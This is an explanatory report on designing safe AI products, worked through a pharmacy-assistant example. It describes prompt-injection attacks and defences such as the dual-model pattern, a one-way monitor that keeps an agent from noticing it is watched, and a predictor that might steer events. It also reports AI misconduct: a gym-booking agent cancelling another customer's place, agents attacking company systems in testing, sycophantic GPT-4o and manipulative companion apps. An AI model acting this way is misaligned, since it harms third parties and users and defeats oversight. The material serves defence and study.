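Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the usual training methods create part of the problem. They say that a model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for answers people like then teaches it to influence people. They propose a system called Scientist AI, whose central part only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It can predict what a schemer would do, but it does not choose its predictions to bring about any particular outcome.

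If a forum post says "two tablets are fine", Scientist AI's training data would record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date, whereas ordinary training would give the model the post as text to imitate. The claim that two tablets are fine is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. The designers reserve the plain factual form for direct measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses still to be judged.

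The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a reasoner should assign to a statement after updating an initial belief on the evidence. Written out, the target for a statement y in a context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the initial belief and Dₙ is the set of n recorded observations. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and the predictor judges those too. The training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing that happens after a prediction goes out may influence which predictor the training selects. This excludes rewarding the predictor for user approval, and any other reward tied to the future state of the world.

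Finally, ordinary code decides whether to release an answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it gives none, then compares the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a customer comes to harm with probability 1 in 1,000 after an answer and 1 in 10,000 without one. The odds are about ten times higher with the answer, so the difference is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If the designers tolerate at most a doubling of the odds, a difference of ln 2 ≈ 0.7, the system withholds the answer. A slightly risky answer can still be released if withholding it is also risky, for example because customers who get no answer guess their dose.

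The same check can supervise an AI agent. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new vulnerability. The surrounding software then compares these estimates with preset limits.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Roughly, to steer events toward a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in many answers at once, in a coordinated way. That is very unlikely to happen by accident unless the errors have a shared cause, as with the pharmacy's layered checks. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the most obvious shared cause, a reward for steering events. The researchers rule out another by assuming that nobody has selected the observations with hostile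 intent. The argument is strong if those are the main causes, but nobody can yet check that on a real system.

The proof also does not cover people misusing a truthful predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, such as a wrong dose copied from an outdated leaflet. It measures danger by what the evidence supports, so it would miss a hazard that nothing in the data suggests.

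So far the predictor exists only as mathematics and a list of requirements, and Lu and Bengio still write of "design requirements". The design depends on a step that turns raw text into labelled observations. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. The pharmacy could not buy such a predictor today, but it could already use one idea from the design by storing each statement about a medicine with its source and date.

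### When nobody can write the specification

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that established methods for building very reliable machines can simply carry over to AI. From 2015 to 2021 he worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for a probe that had to survive in the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part should do. A sensor, for example, had to deliver a specific measurement at set intervals, with noise below a set limit, within a given range of conditions. Engineers could then develop a detailed understanding of the part and test it against that understanding.

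Byrnes asks what the equivalent would be for an AI that founds and runs a company. In 1994, nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon that included a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI that could build such a company would be valuable because nobody can say beforehand what it should do. Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had suggested a long written specification. Byrnes still regards engineering discipline as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but says that nobody yet knows how to apply it to a machine's motives.

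Byrnes argued that even "don't break the law" is a specification only in a weak sense, because nobody understands a trained network well enough to show that it will comply. He was anticipating the common reply that a specification need only list what the system must *not* do. One reader gave STPA as an example of such a specification.

Another reader answered that engineers could at least make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, such as handling a certain kind of request correctly 99.99% of the time. Byrnes accepts that this may be possible, but he distinguishes reliability under known conditions from robustness when conditions change. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at once at high speed in cold rain, and an engineer can predict that without driving it there only by understanding the car deeply. Others noted that developers already write long documents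 about how chatbots should behave, with decent results, and that many people trust this record more than an abstract argument about future systems. One commenter hoped to get reliability from many imperfect copies that check each other, which works only to the extent that the copies fail independently.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about the systems he has in mind, which would act alone for years in a changing world. His objection is weaker against a product whose designers can choose how much to leave to the model. The pharmacy can specify exactly what its order service must do and require every dose on the screen to match the leaflet, and ordinary code can enforce both. When a customer is in crisis, the pharmacy can specify little beyond the first reply. For the rest of that conversation, it has to rely on training whose results it can check by sampling but can't work out in advance.

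## Measures in the software around the model

A language model produces only text. When the pharmacy assistant "places an order", the model writes a request that names a tool and fills in a few fields. An ordinary program then reads the request and either carries it out or rejects it. The chain's engineers write that program, so they can decide in advance which requests it will accept.

Suppose the program accepts only four requests from the model: list the customer's prescriptions, show a leaflet, draft an order and call a pharmacist. Anything else the model writes only appears as text on the customer's screen. Because sending an order is not one of the four requests, the model cannot send one, even if it is confused, badly trained or manipulated by a stranger.

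The guarantee does not cover the text shown to the user. A cold reply harms a person in crisis as soon as they read it, and permissions cannot prevent that.

### Limits on what an output can cause

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access that its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes what can happen without it. An organisation lets an AI agent write to every file so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If the agent could write only to the software it updates, it could not delete the logs, however the request was worded.

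In the pharmacy, least privilege can extend to removing an input field from a tool. The tool that lists prescriptions does not need a customer's name, because the program can take the customer's identity from the login. The model then cannot use the tool to look up anyone else's prescriptions, even by mistake.

The assistant also needs its own account in the ordering system. If it used a pharmacist's account, a customer who manipulated it could do whatever the pharmacist can. Security engineers call a program that is tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy. The misuse would look like the pharmacist's normal work in the log, so the chain would take longer to notice it. The agencies also recommend checking authority at every request, because a permission that was valid at start-up may be out of date when the agent uses it.

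Spending and rate limits contain the harm when other measures fail. The order service could refuse a second 28-day box on the same prescription within 21 days, and cap what the assistant can charge to a customer's card each month. Even if a fault repeated every order a thousand times, no extra boxes would be sent for three weeks. The limit would not stop the first wrong box, and a customer going abroad for two months would need a pharmacist to lift it.

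A delay can make an action reversible. If the dispensary waits 30 minutes before it packs an order, the customer or a pharmacist can easily cancel it in that time, whereas a parcel is hard to recall once it has been posted. The team has to test the cancellation as carefully as the order, since undoing an action may require permissions or information that the action itself did not.

A person should confirm the actions that remain irreversible before the agent takes them. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to choose which actions need approval. Ordinary code should fill in the confirmation screen from the order record, because a model that wrote its own summary could describe one order and submit another. Customers pay less attention the more often an app asks for confirmation, so each action the team makes reversible also helps by removing a request.

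The product also needs a safe state for when a part fails. Switching off is the safe state for many machines, but it does not protect a customer who is running out of blood thinners. Following the hazard analysis, the order service therefore alerts a pharmacist whenever it holds a doubtful order. If the model is down, the app can fall back to a plain list of prescriptions with a reorder button. If the leaflet search is down, it can show the pharmacy's phone number instead of a dose.

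The guidance rests on expert judgement and does not measure how much each practice helps. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and reordering medicine hardly fits that description. The chain's best answer is that its model only drafts orders, so it is much less of an agent than the systems the agencies have in mind. This would stop being true if an update let the model send orders.

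### The gym booking

In April 2026, a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act for its user through websites, email and other services. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which carries a BBC report, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When the man was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether it could move him up. It cancelled the booking of the person who was first on the list and told him he was now third. He asked it to restore the booking, but it could not.

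The story depends on the man's own account. He sells AI products, has deleted his blog post about the incident and declined to talk to the BBC. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism. But the type of flaw he describes is common, and a designer can learn from it even if some details are wrong.

Lu and Bengio trace the cancellation to weak authorisation. The booking service did not check whether the person making a request was entitled to make it, so any customer's account could apparently cancel any other customer's place. The gym's server would have prevented this if it had accepted cancellation requests only from the account that owned the booking or from staff accounts. This rule would have worked whatever the assistant was trying to do, and it would also have stopped a person with some programming skill from cancelling someone else's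 place.

The early bookings may have come from a related mistake, in which the gym's app hid the later dates but its server accepted them. An agent could then get around the limit by sending its requests straight to the server. The pharmacy should therefore enforce its confirmation rule in the order service as well as in the app. For the riskiest medicines, it could also require the customer's fingerprint, which another company's agent cannot supply.

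Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of computing, told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure", though she saw the greater risk in fragile systems like the gym's. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that the latest models will usually reject such behaviour. A better-behaved model would have helped, but a gym cannot choose which models its customers use, and a model that only usually rejects such behaviour gives it little protection. OpenClaw could also have asked its user before taking any action that affects another person. In a notice on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised users to review and approve what their agents do, and it told online services to expect agents to find and exploit flaws like the gym's quickly.

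The case became public in a summer when, according to SigmaLive, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had attacked private companies' systems during testing.

### Text that carries instructions

Attackers, who played no part in the gym customer's case, add another problem, because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If a customer asks the assistant to read an email that contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may follow that sentence as though the customer had written it. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Conventional computers can mark parts of memory as data that the processor must never run as a program, but language models have no equivalent.

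Developers can train models to resist such text or add filters that look for it. Both help, but neither gives a guarantee, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They start from the stricter principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They think a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model is unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

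In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses an action from a fixed list to match the user's request and never receives the result. In plan-then-execute, the model fixes a list of steps before it receives any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the steps are to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can corrupt the email's contents but cannot change its recipient. Code-then-execute is a more flexible version in which the model writes a whole program in advance.

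Two patterns use separate copies of a model. In map-reduce, a copy without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether a file is an invoice, and a later step combines the answers. In the dual-model pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's findings under a label, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the findings.

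With context minimisation, the software deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a search, so the message cannot influence how the model words the reply.

| Pattern | What it makes impossible | What remains possible | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Actions that are not on the list; any influence from what a tool returns | The wrong action from the list | No help with requests the designers did not foresee; no summaries of results |
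| Plan-then-execute | New steps after the model has read untrusted text | False content inside a planned step | No change of plan when the model finds something unexpected |
| Code-then-execute | Changes to the program once it is running | False data passing through the program | The model must be able to write out the whole task in advance |
| Map-reduce | One document affecting how the model treats another | A document that misrepresents itself | Suits only work that splits into separate documents and short answers |
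| Dual model | Untrusted text reaching the model that has the tools | A false value behind a label | The planning model cannot react to what the text contains |
| Context minimisation | The customer's wording shaping the final reply | A distorted search | The reply ignores anything the search left out |

The paper argues from the designs and has no measurements, so a team still has to test whatever it builds.

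One of the paper's ten case studies is a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets, much like the pharmacy's product. Its safer design displays only the leaflet's own words, as the pharmacy's app does for doses, but a user can still manipulate the search so that it leaves out a warning. The pharmacy could prevent that omission by always showing the leaflet's list of people who must not take the medicine, whichever passage the model picks.

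### A forwarded email

Suppose a customer forwards an email that appears to come from a clinic and writes, "Can you reorder what they mention here?" The email contains a line, which the customer has not noticed, requesting strong painkillers for delivery to another address. A single model with tools might read that line and draft the order. With the dual-model pattern, the work goes as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the customer's sentence. It plans to extract the medicines from the email, match them with the customer's prescriptions and draft an order.
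2. The quarantined model reads the email. It can return only entries from the chain's catalogue of medicines, and the software discards anything else.
3. The order service keeps the entries for which the customer has a current prescription. It takes the dose and quantity from the prescription and the address from the customer's account.
4. The app shows the draft, and the customer confirms or cancels it.

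The extra line cannot change the address, because the quarantined model has no output field for one. It can add the painkillers only if the customer already has a prescription for them. A customer with five prescriptions has 2⁵ = 32 possible drafts, counting the empty one. The team can check all 32, but it could never check every possible email. At worst, the draft contains the wrong selection of the customer's prescribed medicines, and it must still pass the 21-day limit and the confirmation screen before anything goes out.

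This design makes the assistant ignore most of what a real clinic might write. If a clinic wrote "halve the warfarin until Thursday's blood test", the quarantined model could return only the catalogue entry for warfarin, and the customer would see a draft order at the old dose. The team could let the model also return a yes or no on whether the email mentions a change of treatment, and send every email marked "yes" to a pharmacist. An attacker could then waste a pharmacist's time, which is tolerable. A wrong "no" would be more serious, so the team would have to measure how often the model gives one.

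### What isolation costs in practice

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built and evaluated a system based on the same division. Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) has a trusted agent and an untrusted one, passes labels between them, and tracks where each labelled item goes. When untrusted data is about to be used as an instruction or in a privileged action, such as sending an email, the software stops and asks the user.

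The tracking covers text that gives the agent no orders but is false, which isolation alone would miss. For example, a user might ask an agent to find and follow a program's installation instructions, and the agent might find a fake page.

The researchers tested PFI with four models from 2024 on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo imitates everyday work such as email and banking, and the operating-system part of AgentBench consists of jobs such as managing files. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most vulnerable model, and the completion rates are averages over all four models.

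| Measure | AgentDojo | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a successful attack, ordinary agent | 39–81% | 95–100% |
| Tasks with a successful attack, PFI | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without a successful attack, ordinary agent | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed without a successful attack, PFI | 55.7% | 67.8% |
| Extra time per task with PFI | 63% | 215% |

The zero attack success rates overstate how well PFI protects users. The researchers counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the software warned the user, since the user might then refuse. An agent that asks about every action would also score zero by that rule. PFI improves on such an agent by asking less often, 1.49 times per AgentDojo task instead of 4.11. No real users answered these questions in the experiment, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may approve requests blindly.

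PFI also completed fewer tasks. In the researchers' comparison of agent designs on AgentDojo, the ordinary agent finished 81% of tasks, counting those in which an attack also succeeded, while PFI finished 62%, about a quarter fewer. In about three-quarters of the failures they examined, the model had misused a label or written a poor query for the untrusted agent. Current models may do better, but confirming that would require repeating the experiment. The AgentBench results are less certain than the AgentDojo ones because they come from only 19 tasks.

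### A layered architecture

Lu and Bengio propose an architecture that would connect measures like these. People specify the goals, limits, unacceptable harms and decisions that need human approval. A component called the context assembly gathers the relevant information, and the scaffold uses it to propose an action, such as a reorder. The harness controls which tools, permissions and network connections are available.

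Before any consequential action, the harness collects evidence. Ordinary software checks the action against the rules, independent verifiers check the proposal, and other checks test whether the target and surroundings match the agent's assumptions. A supervising model estimates the consequences. Lu and Bengio suggest using the disinterested predictor for this role. The harness can then allow the action, add conditions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

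A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and writes nothing the agent can read, so the agent is less likely to notice it and behave differently. Another layer keeps records from all the others for audits and investigations. The whole arrangement can also sit inside a larger one, so a supplier's model, with its own safeguards, would be a single component of the pharmacy's harness.

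Lu and Bengio base the architecture on failures in recent incidents and report no test of it. Its parts are at different stages of development. Permissions, authorisation checks and protected logs are standard in conventional software. Some experiments, including PFI, support isolating untrusted text, but they used older models. Yang's measurements support pairing fixed rules with an AI judge, though not against an attacker who adapts. The predictor is still a mathematical design. Lu and Bengio give no evidence on how well the one-way monitoring works against a capable agent, and no rule for what the harness should do when its sources disagree.

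The pharmacy could build most of this now, with an ordinary AI judge in place of the predictor. It would have to decide for itself what happens when the judge and the fixed rules disagree. The safest rule is probably to let the judge stop an order or send it to a pharmacist, but never approve one that the fixed rules have refused. Otherwise, an attacker who misled the judge would get past the rules as well.

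## Measures in how people use the product

Fixed rules in the order service can block an order for a second box of blood thinners, but they cannot keep a lonely customer from talking to the assistant for three hours every night. Each reply might pass a safety test, but the harm comes from the pattern of use, so testers who grade one answer at a time will miss it.

Long conversations also give uncommon mistakes more chances to occur. Suppose the assistant handles 99% of messages from distressed customers well and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it handles 30 messages without a bad reply is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, so about one in four conversations of that length will include a bad reply. If mistakes cluster, fewer conversations will include bad replies, but those that do will have more of them on average.

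The table lists four harms that can build up this way.

| Harm | Design choices that encourage it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence: the user feels unable to do without the chatbot, or gives up other company for it | Targets for time spent; notifications that invite the user back; unlimited sessions | Measure whether users got what they came for; notify them only about orders; suggest breaks |
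| Flattery, or "sycophancy": the chatbot agrees with users or praises them whatever the merits | Training that rewards answers users like | Test whether the model corrects users who are wrong, and hold back an update that fails |
| False intimacy: the user believes the chatbot cares about them | A persona with feelings and needs; memory used to bring up personal subjects | A plain persona; memory limited to what the task needs |
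| Poor handling of distress | Software that treats each message as a fresh start | Software that tracks risk across the conversation and brings in a person |

### How a target can reward harm

Developers train a model to produce answers that score well, and the score usually combines several things. A simple score might be (1 − w)a + wu, where a is the answer's accuracy, u is the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up, and w is the weight on their approval. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy assistant that he feels fine and wants to stop his blood pressure tablets. An honest answer that he should speak to his doctor first might score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval. A flattering answer praising him for listening to his body might score 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval.

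The honest answer scores higher only when w is below 0.4. At 0.45, training favours the flattering answer, even though accuracy still counts for more than approval. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery or writing a rule that favours it.

People seem to reward flattery. In a live-chat experiment on personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a flattering model raised participants' ratings of its answers by 0.38 points and their intention to return by 0.51. It also raised their conviction that they were in the right by 1.06 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51. A company that tracked only ratings and intention to return would conclude that flattery had improved its product.

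Time spent can mislead in the same way. Suppose a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, tests two replies to "good night". "Sleep well" ends the conversation, while "Are you leaving me already?" keeps one user in five talking for another ten minutes. That is an average gain of two minutes per goodbye, so a team that judges replies by time spent will choose the second. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five used manipulative farewells, such as appeals to guilt, which significantly increased engagement.

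In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their AI companions often expressed needs, which left them feeling responsible for the companion's well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Interviews can't establish how common this is, or whether anyone designed the companions to do it. But there is some evidence of intent elsewhere. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an advocacy piece, leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention."

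The pharmacy chain could instead measure how many customers get an answer without having to ask again the next day. That target has a flaw too, since customers who give up don't ask again either. The chain would need to telephone a sample of customers to find out whether they got an answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

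OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This corresponds to w being too large in the formula above.

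The update then passed most of its checks. It did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because users liked it. It later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded, so the trial and the training had the same weakness.

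OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the guide had an entire section on it. Another sentence in the guide would probably have changed little while the training rewarded something else. It was more useful that OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over personality problems even when the user figures look good.

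### Evidence from controlled trials

In the best-known trial of extended chatbot use, Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

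At the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5) and −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5). But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could be due to the season.

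The features that the researchers did assign at random had small effects. At equal daily use, people using the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence and 0.03 points lower on loneliness than people using text. But they also used it 42% longer each day, 6.16 minutes against 4.35, which a comparison at equal use leaves out, and the voice's advantages faded with heavier use.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the design choice more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", that is, inclined to show emotion, claim life experience and take a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

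| Outcome (100-point scales) | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Relying on the AI between sessions | 2.7 points higher |

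The appeal faded but users stayed attached, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. Appeal and attachment were both highest for the moderately relationship-seeking versions. A company that adjusts its chatbot until users like it best could therefore end up close to the setting that attaches them most, without intending to. Kirk and colleagues also note that short-term ratings, which developers typically train on, overstate how much people will like such a model later.

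The evidence against giving models memory is weaker. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that remembered earlier chats and found no effect on how appealing it was. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One model remembered previous conversations, another had the user's answers to an intake survey, and a third had no information about the user. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the model and how useful they found it more than personalisation did, but personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information. Five days is a short time for memory to matter, though, since the model has little to remember.

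Flattery from AI may also affect how people feel about one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,400 American adults had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had none. The researchers chose situations where users were considering something unwise, so the harm is probably smaller in ordinary use.

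Other results are evidence against treating chatbots as inherently harmful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to support students' well-being, and found that it helped them maintain positive feelings. This is encouraging for products with a different target, but Flourish differed from a companion in many ways, so its target may not explain the result.

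For the pharmacy, the evidence supports a plain, polite persona. Relationship-seeking warmth would not make the assistant more helpful and would probably make some customers more attached to it. The chain could also run a short pilot first, as Akbulut and colleagues did with 119 people over two days before their trial. They saw the model escalating the emotion in conversations and rewrote its instructions. A pilot like that is cheap, and testing with single questions could easily have missed the problem.

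### Age checks and separate settings for minors

A company can offer minors a more restricted product only if it can tell which users are minors. It can ask for identity documents, estimate age from a photo of the user's face, infer age from how someone uses the account, or receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system. Asking for a date of birth stops few children who want to get in.

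Age estimates from faces are often wrong for people near the legal age limit. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation programs in 2024, the best was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 3.9 years, which would give the following error rates.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds who must prove their age another way |
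|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 30% |
| 21 | 10% | 60% |
| 25 | 1% | 90% |

A stricter threshold keeps out more children but also sends more adults to a second check, usually of an identity document. This reduces their privacy, because it can link their legal names to their most intimate conversations. Age brackets from the operating system reveal much less, but a child who borrows a parent's phone will appear to be an adult.

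In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it began predicting users' ages from signals such as the hours when they are active. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Character.AI, a companion service facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day.

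Removing the feature protects the children the company identifies, whatever the model would have told them. Separate settings depend much more on how the model responds. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which reports the rating, warns that teenagers may also move to apps with fewer safeguards, which neither approach can prevent.

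The pharmacy already has dates of birth in its prescription records, which are more reliable than any estimate of age. Its remaining problem is teenagers who log in with a parent's account.

### What companion chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots for minors. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) relies heavily on disclosure. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise, warn that it may not suit some minors, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break. These measures all inform users, which is the last and weakest step in the order of safety measures. An operator can comply with all three without changing what it rewards in training or how the chatbot says goodbye.

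SB 243 also imposes duties beyond disclosure. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for known minors. But the only step the law specifies for the protocol is a notice referring the user to a crisis service.

Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that California's law is more limited and more focused on disclosure than Washington's or Oregon's. New York's earlier law, in force since November 2025, also combines disclosures with a crisis protocol, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Two laws signed in autumn 2026 regulate design much more directly.

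| Law | Design duties | Duties that disclosure alone can meet |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Crisis protocol; measures against sexual content for known minors | AI notice; break reminders; suitability warning; published protocol and yearly reports |
| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | Crisis protocol with further intervention if the user remains at risk | AI notice; break reminders for minors; published protocol and yearly reports |
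| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Crisis protocol that covers eating disorders; measures to stop the chatbot claiming to be human or using manipulative engagement techniques on minors | AI notice every three hours, or every hour for minors; published protocol |
| New York's second law (January 2027) | No flattery, claimed emotions or ten other "unsafe" features for minors; age checks | None of the main duties |
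| California's Adam's Law (July 2027) | Restricted default settings for minors; crisis protocol; measures against flattery and romance | AI notices; published child safety policy |

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The law, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors. By default, a minor's chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator can avoid the errors and loss of privacy that come with age checks by applying the child protections to everyone.

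The time limits go well beyond the trial evidence. The heaviest user in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and every participant in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was an adult. Neither study tested a two-hour limit for children, though such a limit may well be sensible. The bans on flattery and on claims of emotion have better support.

New York's law has wider effects for ordinary businesses, since New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation. It bans twelve features unless the operator has checked that the user is an adult. Operators must offer more than one way to check, including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must generally delete the data immediately afterwards. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban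 on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. For example, it could be hard to say when encouragement becomes flattery.

SB 243 exempts chatbots that companies use only for customer service. New York exempts them only if they cannot respond on other topics, and the pharmacy assistant probably can. The chain would then have to check ages or avoid all twelve features for everyone. One of these features is using health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. If a 17-year-old mentioned a penicillin allergy last week, the assistant could not use that today and would have to rely on the pharmacy's own records.

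### A customer in crisis

Late one evening, a customer asks the assistant when his sleeping tablets will arrive. He then mentions that he has hardly slept since his wife left, and ten minutes later he asks how many of the tablets would be dangerous. Ordinary customers send messages like each of these every day. Even the last question might come from a parent whose toddler has just opened the packet.

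The safest reply is the same whoever is asking. It gives no quantity, asks whether anyone has taken the tablets, and shows buttons that call the emergency services, a poison line and a suicide helpline. This gets the parent help quickly without giving the man a dose to act on. Clinicians can write the reply in advance, so the model only has to detect when to show it.

The next measure is a flag that only a member of staff can remove. Ordinary software flags the conversation when a classifier detects a possible crisis, and the model then cannot return to chatting about deliveries just because the next message sounds cheerful. The order service also sends any order from a flagged conversation to a pharmacist, who can supply fewer tablets at a time. Blocking the order could leave the customer without medicine that he cannot safely stop taking.

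The chain also has to avoid overwhelming its staff. Suppose that 200 of the million monthly conversations involve someone in crisis, and that the classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. It would mark 190 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, far too many for staff to take over. The chain can show the helpline in all of these conversations, because an unnecessary helpline message does little harm. A slower second check, which reads the whole conversation, might keep 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 171 real cases and about 200 false ones, or roughly 12 conversations a day for staff to take over.

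In this example, the chain shows 19 people the helpline but doesn't contact them, and does neither for another ten. These figures are invented, but any real system will also miss some people. The assistant should therefore have a button on every screen for reaching a person, whether or not the classifier has flagged anything. Staff other than the pharmacists who check doses should answer, and at night the button should connect to a crisis line instead of taking a message.

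Testers need to run whole conversations, including some in which the danger is clear only from several messages read together. If 300 independent scripts produce no missed handovers, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate for conversations like the scripted ones. Clinicians should write the scripts, since engineers are likely to make the signs of danger too obvious.

The team also has to decide what the assistant remembers the next morning. If it forgets everything overnight, it could greet the man cheerfully and offer to reorder his tablets. Adam's Law allows a chatbot to keep information that is necessary for a child's safety. New York's law has no such exception, so, read literally, it would stop the assistant from using a 17-year-old's suicidal message from the previous day. The state's attorney general can write rules under the law, which could settle whether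 this use is allowed.

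## Turning the design into evidence others can check

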